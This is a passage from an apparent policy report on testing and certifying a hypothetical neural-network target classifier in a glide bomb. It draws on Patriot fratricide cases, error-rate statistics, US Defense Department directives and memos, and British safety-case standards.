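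Unlike limits on area and time, a limit on target class depends on the classifier itself to enforce it. An order to attack only tanks does not protect a truck that the network classifies as a tank. Such a limit can still reduce the risk. Suppose the network labels 30% of civilian trucks as military trucks and 2% as tanks. Removing military trucks from the attack list would reduce the share of civilian trucks misidentified as permitted targets from 32% to 2%. But the air force would know this only if it had tested the network on civilian trucks.

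Engineers can enforce some class limits without the network, such as the length rule that excludes long buses. The rule's 5-metre minimum would also stop the bomb from selecting a person on foot, but it would not protect people inside or next to a vehicle.

Containment also shifts much of the work from the test team to the people planning each attack. A test result can remain useful as long as the network and conditions stay the same, but a count of civilian vehicles may be out of date within an hour. An enemy can also move its tanks into a village, where even a small search area contains many confusers.

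Containment can therefore justify using a partly tested classifier over open desert or a monitored stretch of sea, but it does not replace certification in populated areas. In farmland with 50 trucks and tractors per square kilometre, a search of 5 square kilometres at a 5% risk would require a misidentification rate of about 0.02%. Showing that the network met this rate would take nearly 15,000 error-free trials.

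## Errors in service: what the operational record shows

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Early the next month, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system, much larger than a seeker, but like a rule-based seeker it relied on hand-written recognition rules. Investigators published an unusual amount about how it went wrong.

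### The Tornado and the anti-radiation missile rule

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer sorts them into classes such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In Iraq, Patriot batteries had orders to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air defence role but could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, reports that the Patriot system's computer recognised hostile missiles by characteristics such as their flight profile and the lack of a transponder reply to a radio query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began descending towards the airfield.

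The exact criteria are not public, but an invented version shows the problem. Suppose the rule classifies any object as an anti-radiation missile if it descends towards the battery at 200 to 1,200 metres a second and does not answer the query. A Tornado descending at 250 metres a second with a dead transponder meets every condition. If the enemy's anti-radiation missiles all fly faster than 600 metres a second, engineers can raise the lower limit to 500, and the Tornado no longer qualifies. The inquiry concluded that the actual criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. However, a tighter rule could miss a slower missile that intelligence officers did not know about.

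Several other things went wrong. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a relayed link to headquarters and a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

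The operators saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it, received no answer and fired. They had about a minute to decide according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study of the human side of the system. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

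According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures. The British finding is more useful to a designer, because some transponders will always fail and a recognition rule has to allow for that.

### The F/A-18 and the untested assumption

After the Tornado loss, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

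Hawley believes the interceptor's seeker then searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18. In his 2007 report, he says only that Patriot misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile, so the seeker's role is his interpretation. If he is right, a seeker test that always included a real target would not have revealed the danger.

Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but Hawley found that nobody had verified this in testing, so the Army was relying on a catch rate (the term used for the glide bomb) that it had never measured.

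### Two losses, three error rates

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign. Only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot defended, and batteries engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could cause a loss. The table uses two million observations as an example.

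| Two losses divided by | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 0.005% |
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft | 2 million | 0.0001% |

The first rate is much higher because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, as trucks outnumber tanks in the glide bomb example. To show beforehand that the rate per sortie was below 0.005%, testers would have needed about 61,000 independent sorties without an error, more than coalition aircraft flew in the campaign.

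The number of friendly-fire incidents depends on the definition. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) reports that three out of 12 attacks were on friendly targets. The Defense Science Board also lists three friendly-fire incidents, but in the third an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The 2004 article quotes Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a battery, as saying that crews saw missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. The two losses therefore understate how often the system misclassified what it detected.

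### *Atlantic Conveyor*

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired Exocet anti-ship missiles at a British carrier group. The missiles hit the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, and twelve people died. An Exocet flies towards its target's expected position, then switches on a radar seeker to search for a suitably large echo. According to the government's explanation in Hansard (1983), British ships had fired chaff, which creates false radar echoes, and the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" but locked on to *Atlantic Conveyor* at the edge of their search area.

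Much else remains in dispute. Brooks (2022), in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, compares the official inquiry with ships' logs and witness accounts. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the group, thought the pilots had probably fired at the frigate *Ambuscade*. Brooks, a former officer of *Atlantic Conveyor*, thinks they aimed at the carrier *Hermes*, and that the missiles lost their lock in the chaff and acquired a new target.

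The inquiry found that *Hermes* had ordered the container ship to turn to a heading of 040 degrees, which exposed its side to the missiles and made it a larger radar target. As a possible explanation, Brooks infers that the order should have been to turn 40 degrees to port, which would have pointed the stern at the missiles.

Whether the seeker made an error depends on its specification. If its rule was to choose a large echo, it worked as designed, although the rule did not distinguish a carrier from a container ship. The attack also cannot provide an error rate, because two missiles flying close together through the same chaff amount to little more than one trial.

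### Neural classifiers in combat

There is much less public evidence about neural classifiers in war. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and Russia and Ukraine have both used drones with onboard machine vision. But independent figures for accuracy in combat are scarce, and no government appears to have published as detailed an inquiry into a neural seeker's mistake as the one into the Tornado.

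Makers' success rates are poor evidence of classifier accuracy because they often measure something else. Suppose a company reports that 80% of its drones hit their targets. If pilots chose each target and the software only followed it, the figure measures tracking, not whether the software can tell a tank from a truck. If the company left out drones that lost their video link, the true hit rate may also be lower. In an independent count, someone other than the maker would include every drone launched and establish what each one hit, if anything.

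Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) uses the Tornado case to argue that a similar error can now lie in training data and model weights. Investigators with the original image and the exact network could still reproduce the decision. If the network had classified a truck carrying pipes as a tank, they could test whether it did the same without the pipes. But there would be no written criterion to tighten, so the developer would have to retrain and requalify the network.

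### Why combat rarely yields an error rate

Suppose an air force drops 100 glide bombs meant for tanks and later finds that 63 hit tanks and 7 hit trucks, but can't identify what the other 30 hit. It could report that 90% of the identified hits were correct, but the figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 63%, if the other 30 all hit trucks, to 93%, if they all hit tanks. The unidentified hits are unlikely to resemble the identified ones, because inspectors can reach some places more easily than others.

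The misidentification rate is even harder to calculate, because it also depends on how many trucks the bombs examined and ignored. The seven known errors give a rate of 10% if the bombs examined 70 trucks, but 0.1% if they examined 7,000. Nobody on the ground counts the trucks a bomb passes over or the hidden tanks it misses. A bomb could record the objects it examines, but the explosion destroys its memory.

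First accounts may also be wrong about which weapon was responsible. When three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait in March 2026, the early speculation was that ground-based air defences were responsible. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down all three. If so, a database compiled from the first reports would have attributed the error to the wrong system.

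Secrecy delays corrections and keeps some from the public. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. According to its public summary, investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

### What a seeker would have to record

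To make combat data useful for qualification, the glide bomb would have to send its records out before impact, and someone would have to add what happened afterwards:

| Record | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Image of every object examined, including those ignored | Rerunning decisions and counting non-targets |
| Scores, thresholds and monitor outputs | Finding near misses |
| Exact version of the network and its software | Reproducing an error |
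| Time, position, viewing angle and weather | Comparing combat with the test conditions |
| Operator's display, answer and delay | Measuring the catch rate |
| What the object really was | Separating correct decisions from errors |

The bomb need not send much data. A radar image of 128 by 128 cells, at 8 bits a cell, is about 16 kilobytes. If the bomb examines 20 trucks and a tank, the 21 images total about 2.8 million bits, which a link with a capacity of a million bits a second could send in three seconds. However, jamming could block the link, and the bombs that sent no data might be the ones working in the hardest conditions.

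The last row of the table requires people or other sensors. Analysts could use drone video or site visits to check a random sample of the objects that the bombs examined. If they investigated only complaints, they would miss errors that nobody survived to report.

Allies also need to agree on a format for technical data. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* gives difficulty in getting American technical data in a compatible format as one reason the Tornado inquiry took 12 months.

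### Learning through use

Some weaknesses appear only when troops use a system, which is the best argument for fielding early. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents are more likely when developers hear from operators only during final testing, too late to change the basic design. Hawley similarly criticises one-way development, and says that users of newly automated systems need a period to discover what the systems can really do. If the glide bomb would replace artillery that hits more civilians, delaying it until every test is complete could also lead to more deaths.

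*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for certification before the contract award. It contends that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. Patriot's history gives this view some support. The Army fielded the system in 1984, anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, and the classification problem persisted in 2003. Hawley reports that similar incidents occurred in a 2006 test of upgraded software and were still occurring in tests when he wrote in 2017.

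Warning signs had appeared in use, but the Army was slow to act on them. It eventually added oversight of firing decisions and trained crews on incidents like those of 2003. Immediately after the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to ask when a ballistic missile is approaching, but luckily no more came.

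Learning about a neural seeker's errors through use in service may mean harming civilians who never agreed to take part. The amount of harm also depends on the quality of the records. If investigators confirm only one in ten attacks on civilian vehicles, the air force will have made ten such attacks, on average, by the time they confirm the first. It is hard to justify calling early use a test without a reliable way to find the errors.

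Developers could learn much of the same without a live weapon from captive flights over the war zone, because the seeker would be exposed to local trucks and terrain. Such flights cannot show how an enemy will respond once bombs start hitting its tanks. To learn that, an air force would have to use some live weapons. It could begin with a few in areas without civilians and, after the first confirmed attack on a wrong target, suspend their use until investigators had replayed the attack.

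## What United States guidance requires

Suppose an American programme office takes over the hypothetical glide bomb. Developers trained its neural classifier on labelled images and then froze the weights, and the bomb can attack with its data link switched off. The office has to deal with a directive, a testing manual, two guidebooks, a safety standard and several memos, only some of which are binding.

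### Which documents bind the programme

The Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, issues directives and manuals that its services and agencies must follow. Two of them matter most for the glide bomb. Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, took effect in January 2023. Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems, followed in December 2024. They apply to the bomb's manufacturer only through its contract, as does MIL-STD-882E, the department's system safety standard.

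Guidebooks describe good practice, and a test team can depart from them. A memo that carries an order from the defense secretary binds the officials it addresses, but one that states principles may have little effect. In 2021 the Pentagon circulated six tenets for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office later questioned officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets came in a memo and were "not a department instruction".

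Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, the answers suggest that a programme should not rely on advice to ensure that its seeker is monitored.

| Document | Force | Main effect on the glide bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding | Realistic tests, senior approval, new tests after changes |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding, with exceptions that the operational test director can approve | Withheld test images, testing after fielding |
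| MIL-STD-882E | Binding if the contract cites it | Hazard analysis and formal acceptance of risk |
| Guidebooks of February and September 2025 | Advice | Methods for developmental testers |
| Responsible AI memo of 2021 | Principles | Oversight, verification and monitoring |

### Testing and approval under the directive

Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification and validation of a weapon's hardware and software. Verification checks that engineers built what they specified, and validation checks that the result does its job. The directive also requires realistic developmental and operational tests to show that the weapon functions as anticipated against an enemy who adapts and takes practical countermeasures. For the glide bomb, testers would therefore need tanks under netting and among farm buildings, as well as in the open.

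"As anticipated" means less for a neural classifier than for a hand-written rule. Engineers can use a length limit to work out what the rule-based bomb should do with a 12-metre bus. The neural bomb's developers base their expectations mainly on earlier tests. If those tests gave a misidentification rate of 2%, a bomb that mistakes one truck in 50 for a tank is working as anticipated.

Because the bomb can attack without an operator, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. It needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Weapons whose operators select every target are generally exempt. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent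 military need.

The reviewers have to consider whether the testing matches the potential consequences of an unintended attack. The directive gives no more specific standard for how much evidence is enough. This standard supports asking for more trials if the bomb will search farmland than if it will search open desert, but the officials still have to choose the number.

Changes to the weapon after operational testing require further verification and testing. The directive calls for regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that a change has not damaged anything, and a search for new operating states. In the rule-based bomb, the states might be "search", "track", "attack" and "abort". If an engineer adds a state called "attack without confirmation", it is clearly new and needs testing.

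Retraining a neural classifier may change what a bomb attacks without creating a new state. The bomb still searches, tracks and attacks, but it may now attack combine harvesters. A team that looked only for new states would miss this, though regression tests would catch it if the stored images included harvesters. The programme should therefore run fresh classification tests whenever the weights change, even if the rest of the software is identical.

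### The update that the White House ordered

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the secretary to update the directive within 90 days and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, so the deadline was 3 September. No replacement appears to have been published by early December. The 2023 version, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed as the latest in March, is therefore the only text an outsider can apply to the bomb.

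The memorandum gives some idea of what an updated directive might contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and rigorous testing, and defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive used this definition, testing a classifier only on the farmland and weather in its training images would probably not be enough.

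The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days (by 3 October). Officials must send them to the White House for review before publication "where appropriate", and some may be classified. A separate roadmap is to include an AI test range, if Congress funds it. Standard methods could make results from different seekers easier to compare, but they may not include a limit on misidentification.

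CSIS argues that the definition of a weapon should also cover software that assigns targets to drones and munitions, because this software can decide to attack. The change would make little difference to the glide bomb, which chooses its own target. It would matter if a neural network on the ground mistook another object for a tank and sent that object's coordinates to an ordinary guided bomb. The mistake would be just as dangerous, but the bomb would contain no classifier to test.

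### Four sets of images

Manual 5000.101 is the most detailed binding document for a neural seeker. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because the department considers test procedures for this method the most mature. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. GAO describes changes to testing policy planned by the end of 2026, so a programme should check for a newer version before using the manual.

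DoD separates the data into four sets. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Data set | Purpose | For the glide bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the model | Images of 300 trucks and 40 tanks |
| Validation | Developers tune its settings | More images from the same collection |
| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished model | Images kept out of training |
| Independent test | Testers evaluate operational performance | New trucks, tanks and farmland that the developers have never seen |

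The independent test set must contain familiar and unfamiliar examples, and allow for spurious or faulty inputs. Testers withhold it from the developers, as MSTAR's evaluators did with some of their images. It should also grow over time.

A programme could follow these rules and still get a misleading result. The independent set must have "no common instance" with the other three, but an instance in machine learning is usually a single example. Unless testers reserve whole vehicles and sites for the independent set, it could therefore include a photograph of a truck taken a second after one in another set.

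The independent set may also consist entirely of synthetic images. The manual requires validation and accreditation of simulations, but this is difficult for a neural classifier, so an authority should insist on real images of civilian vehicles.

The manual's other provisions address several weaknesses of neural classifiers:

- **Different models from the same data.** Testers have to consider that repeated training runs can produce different models. Evidence from one run does not automatically cover another.
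- **Conversion.** They have to consider the effects of compressing a model or moving it to different hardware.
- **Access.** The programme manager has to make training data and technical details of the model available to testers. This avoids a situation in which the government owns a seeker but cannot investigate its errors.
- **Deliberate attack.** Live-fire testing must include attempts to fool the model, poison its data or extract information from it.
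- **Service.** The programme has to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, and testers have to support monitoring and the option of returning to an earlier version.

In the manual, tests of the model inside the complete weapon "must include" certain activities, but tests of the model by itself only "may include" others. A programme under pressure could therefore give less attention to the bench tests, where it can run the most images. The manual also requires a strategy for assessing safety in critical AI functions. Its short description of system safety mentions "unnecessary harm to users, equipment, or other systems", but not harm to people near the target. These are examples and not a full definition, so the glide bomb's programme can and should add harm to people on the ground.

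### Accuracy can hide the important error

The manual names accuracy, precision and recall as examples of model metrics. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Precision is the share of "tank" declarations that are right, and recall is another name for probability of detection. Take the seeker from the earlier base-rate example, which detects 90% of tanks and misidentifies 2% of trucks:

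| Scene | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tanks and 10 trucks | 94% | 98% | 90% |
| 10 tanks and 1,000 trucks | 98% | 31% | 90% |

Most of the bomb's "tank" declarations in the second scene are wrong, but its accuracy is higher there because it correctly ignores many trucks. Precision reveals the problem only if the test has a realistic number of trucks.

The manual allows programmes to add metrics that fit their mission, and the glide bomb's office should add the misidentification rate for each kind of civilian vehicle.

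Testers also have to define what makes a test adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the test images differ from the training images and identifying which combinations of features in the operating area are missing from the data. Both are useful, but neither provides a pass mark.

### What the guidebooks add

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook is for government teams that test AI during development. It does not cover systems whose only AI is hand-written procedures. For machine learning, it recommends involving testers before developers have settled the data and design, and checking that each requirement can be tested in practice as well as in principle.

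Suppose the glide bomb's customer asks for a misidentification rate below 0.01% in each of 200 combinations of vehicle, angle and ground. By the zero-error formula, testers would need 29,956 independent trials for each combination, or almost 6 million in total. Testers who join after the contract can only report that they cannot verify the requirement, whereas those who join earlier can propose a looser limit for each combination or a tighter limit on where crews may use the bomb. Under the guidebook, test results should help shape plans for using a system.

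It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to supplement physical tests. The network layer in the simulation example adds up 100 cells, each multiplied by +0.1 or −0.1. If no cell's brightness changes by more than 1 unit, the sum changes by at most 10. If the sum is 15 below the level that would count in favour of "tank", no change of this size can raise it to that level. This calculation covers every such image, so engineers don't have to test each one. A real network has many layers, so the calculation is much harder and often gives loose limits. The proof also covers only small changes to one image, so it would not cover an image of a different truck.

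The department warns that usual test designs can miss sudden changes, which implies that test points should be closer together. Closer spacing quickly increases the number of trials. Testing ten look-down angles instead of five would double the glide bomb's matrix from 200 cells to 400, and the error-free trials needed to bound the error rate in every cell at 10% would rise from 5,800 to 11,600.

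Certification is another difficulty, and the guidebook includes a table that relates certification needs to machine-learning issues. Retraining the classifier could leave the glide bomb's radio and wings unchanged, so much of the evidence on interoperability and airworthiness would still apply, but the safety authority would need new evidence on misidentification. A programme that listed which evidence depends on the classifier before retraining it could repeat only the relevant tests.

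The department calls the February guidebook an initial release and plans to say more about safety engineering in later releases. Its September 2025 guidebook, on autonomous systems, covers in more detail what happens after the classifier makes a decision, including the runtime monitors discussed earlier. Both guidebooks are advisory, so neither can impose a limit on the glide bomb.

### Hazards and accepted risk

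Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers identify each hazard, rate the severity and likelihood of the accident it could cause, and combine the two into a risk level. That level determines who may accept the remaining risk, and the department allows only more senior officials to accept higher risks. For the glide bomb, one hazard would be an attack on an occupied civilian truck.

The standard treats software differently from hardware because the probability of a software failure is hard to determine. Engineers instead rate how severe an accident would be and how much control the software has. A function that can kill people with no chance for anyone to intervene belongs in the most demanding class, which calls for analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing.

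This suits the rule-based bomb well. For the neural bomb, the programme would have to replace part of the code analysis with evidence about training data and performance, and the safety authority would have to accept the replacement.

The standard also ranks remedies, with eliminating a hazard through design first and warnings, procedures and training last. A rule that makes the bomb reject every object longer than 9 metres therefore ranks above an instruction telling crews to avoid long buses. The standard provides general categories of probability but does not specify how often a seeker may mistake a truck for a tank.

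Directive 3000.09, Manual 5000.101 and the June memorandum also do not state a numerical limit on misidentification or how many trials are sufficient. Some flexibility is sensible, because an anti-ship missile over open sea and a bomb over farmland need different limits. But two offices could follow the same documents and apply very different standards. One might field the glide bomb after 29 error-free trials on trucks, which bound the error rate at 10%, and the other after 2,995, which bound it at 0.1%. The customer therefore has to specify the limit, the confidence level and the kinds of non-target in the weapon's own requirements.

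### Fewer reviewers and new organisations

This leaves much to the judgement of testers and reviewers, and there are now fewer of them. The operational test office was cut in 2025, and KJZZ reports a staff shortage in the division that helps teach the department's responsible AI guidelines. The division had authority to hire 10 people in 2023, but only three posts were filled in February 2026, and GAO found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and clarify who does what.

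Hegseth has created new organisations to buy drones and autonomous weapons faster. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July on his order for a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who answers directly to senior leaders. In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The planners aim for an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's approved mission includes working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems.

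National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects the new portfolio office to handle development testing and a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority. This could help testers get access to weapons early, as the February guidebook recommends. It would also put the people who must deliver weapons quickly close to those who decide whether the weapons work.

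The proposal partly follows existing practice, because the services already have their own operational test agencies. But those agencies are separate from the offices that develop weapons. A new command would need a similar separation, and the Pentagon's independent test office would need enough staff to check the command's work.

### Faster approval of counter-drone weapons

The clearest example of the new approach is a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. It covers systems for stopping drones, so it would not apply to the glide bomb, but it would cover an interceptor with a similar neural seeker. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists several changes:

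- When another service or agency has already approved a component, configuration or test result, officials must use that evidence to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat.
- If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while others finish the paperwork.
- Services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
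- Officials must weigh the risk of delay along with the risk of using the system, and explain any refusal in writing.

Suppose the Army has tested an interceptor at a desert base, and the Navy wants to use it against the same threat at a harbour. The Navy should reuse the Army's evidence on hardware such as the motor and fuze, but run new misidentification trials. The desert tests included few of the gulls, fishing boats and light aircraft that the interceptor's neural classifier might mistake for the threat, and the classifier may also behave differently against sea and cloud.

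*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes the rule on safety reviews as covering the same "system, configuration and use case". Retraining gives a classifier new weights, which could reasonably count as a new configuration. But if officials first ask whether retraining has created a new risk, they may need the tests they hope to avoid. A simple solution is to presume that new weights are a material change to the classifier, but not to the rest of the weapon.

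Hegseth reissued the memo on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. The earlier version sent them through a deputy general counsel, who was also to help coordinate a fielding review. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

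### How the risk of delay compares

Supporters of faster approval make a serious argument that people may die while a useful weapon waits. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the task force, who said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The revised targeting doctrine obtained by Bloomberg News makes a similar argument about the speed of war, but also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying exclusively on AI.

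Whether it is worth waiting for more trials depends on where the interceptor would be used. Suppose it has passed 29 trials without an error, so its misidentification rate could still be almost 10%. Reaching 299 error-free trials would take two months and lower that upper bound to 1%. Each month without the interceptor, one drone attack that it would have stopped gets through.

| Base | Harmless aircraft examined each month | False attacks the 29 trials cannot rule out in two months | Drone attacks let through by waiting |
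|---|---|---|---|
| Busy harbour | 100 | Up to 20 | 2 |
| Remote airfield | 5 | Up to 1 | 2 |

The middle figures are upper bounds on the average, and the true number could be far lower. Hitting a crewed light aircraft is also much worse than hitting a hobby drone. Even so, an interim approval is easier to defend at the remote airfield than at the harbour. The memo does not authorise compromises to public safety, but officials must explain a refusal in writing, which may discourage a cautious official from refusing. Approvals should have to state both the error rate that testing has ruled out and the number of harmless objects that the weapon will examine.

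CSIS also argues more broadly for speed, saying that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. Elsewhere it says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest, so Russia's lead may be smaller than the first claim suggests. Combat also rarely yields a misidentification rate, as the service record of earlier weapons showed.

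CSIS's proposal is more cautious than its rhetoric. CSIS recommends experimenting during American training and exercises, and building evaluation and risk assessment around the AI. For a neural seeker, this could mean captive flights over an exercise area. These flights would still need people to label the images, protect the independent test set and investigate the errors, and faster approvals would not provide those people.

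## What British and NATO guidance requires

In Britain, the glide bomb's developer would have to write a safety case showing that the weapon is safe enough for a stated use. An authority would then decide whether the case is convincing. American guidance relies more on a set sequence of tests and approvals, although both countries use tests and safety analysis.

### Arguing that the bomb is safe

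The British approach is based on two Defence Standards, 00-056 on safety management and 00-055 on software and other programmable parts. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, standard 00-055 already covers machine learning as well as ordinary software.

The main claim for the glide bomb might be that it is acceptably safe to use against tanks in open farmland. That claim could depend on four others:

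| Claim | Evidence for the neural bomb | Difference for the rule-based bomb |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks only inside the permitted area | Tests of navigation and the boundary monitor | None |
| It mistakes fewer than 0.1% of the trial population of trucks for tanks | 2,995 error-free trials | Engineers can exclude some vehicles by their length |
| The trial trucks represent those it will meet | Surveys of vehicles, ground and weather | Only features that affect the rules matter |
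| Crews use it only in open farmland | Training and release procedures | None |

The main claim fails if any of the four supporting claims is false. An authority that is 95% confident in each may be only 80% confident in all of them together, because the four 5% doubts can add up to 20%.

The third claim shows the advantage of a safety case. A test report can give the result of 2,995 trials without explaining why the trucks in those trials resemble the ones near a future target. In a safety case, the developer has to justify that assumption, and a reviewer can ask whether all the trials took place on the same kind of ground.

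The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it to win approval. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because people widely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. A seeker's developers could become complacent in the same way after hundreds of hours of captive flight.

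Reviewers also lack an agreed way to measure the evidence for AI. For conventional software, standards such as IEC 61508 list safety measures developers should apply at each level of risk. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) finds these lists insufficient for AI. It suggests adding AI measures that are as effective as the conventional ones at the same level, but notes that the standards define no metrics for effectiveness. Two competent panels could therefore disagree about the same case for the glide bomb.

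The contrast with American practice may be narrowing. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that American defence programmes write an assurance plan covering a system's whole life.

### Justifying the choice of a neural network

JSP 936 turns the five ethical principles in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) into instructions for ministry staff. In the directive, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but the ministry describes much of it as an "ideal end state". A programme that cannot yet comply has to assess the extra risk and plan how it will comply.

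The directive defines AI broadly, and its chart of AI methods includes expert systems, which rely on hand-written knowledge. The directive could therefore cover the rule-based bomb, whereas the Pentagon's guidebook treats hand-written AI as ordinary software.

For AI components with a major risk or higher, a team should record why it chose AI over existing technology. The glide bomb's team might show that the neural network finds many more camouflaged tanks than the rules do. It would then have to weigh that benefit against the loss of traceability from requirements to code. If the uncertainty in the evidence is too great, the ministry instructs that "AI must not be adopted". This is stronger than anything in the American guidebooks, but the ministry doesn't say how much uncertainty is too much.

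### Operating limits and performance targets

JSP 936 requires the team to define the conditions in which the classifier is meant to work and to set limits on its behaviour, such as limits on area, time or function. The team must also show that it behaves safely outside those conditions. If the conditions for the glide bomb exclude snow, for example, testers have to show what the bomb does when snow starts to fall after release.

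*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) contrasts the usual engineering practice of halting a system outside its validated conditions with the military need to keep operating. Halting may be the safest response, but it is not always acceptable in war. For example, an air defence system that shuts down during an attack leaves people unprotected. Designers of a glide bomb can more easily choose to have it abort in snow, because the usual result is just a wasted bomb.

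Performance targets must suit the operating conditions, and the required confidence depends on the risk of failure. Where AI replaces an older system, the ministry suggests that the team may be able to show performance that is "Globally At Least Equivalent". The result depends on how the team measures equivalence. In this invented comparison, there are 0.5 trucks per square kilometre:

| | Old rule-based bomb | New neural bomb |
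|---|---|---|
| Misidentification rate | 2% | 1% |
| Area searched | 5 km² | 20 km² |
| Average number of trucks misidentified in a full search | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The neural bomb makes half as many errors per truck but twice as many per search, because it examines four times as many trucks. An authority should ask for both comparisons and for separate results for each kind of vehicle.

### Data and verification

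The directive divides data into three sets. Developers fit the model on training data and use test data to decide when it is good enough. A separate team then checks it on verification data. All the data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.

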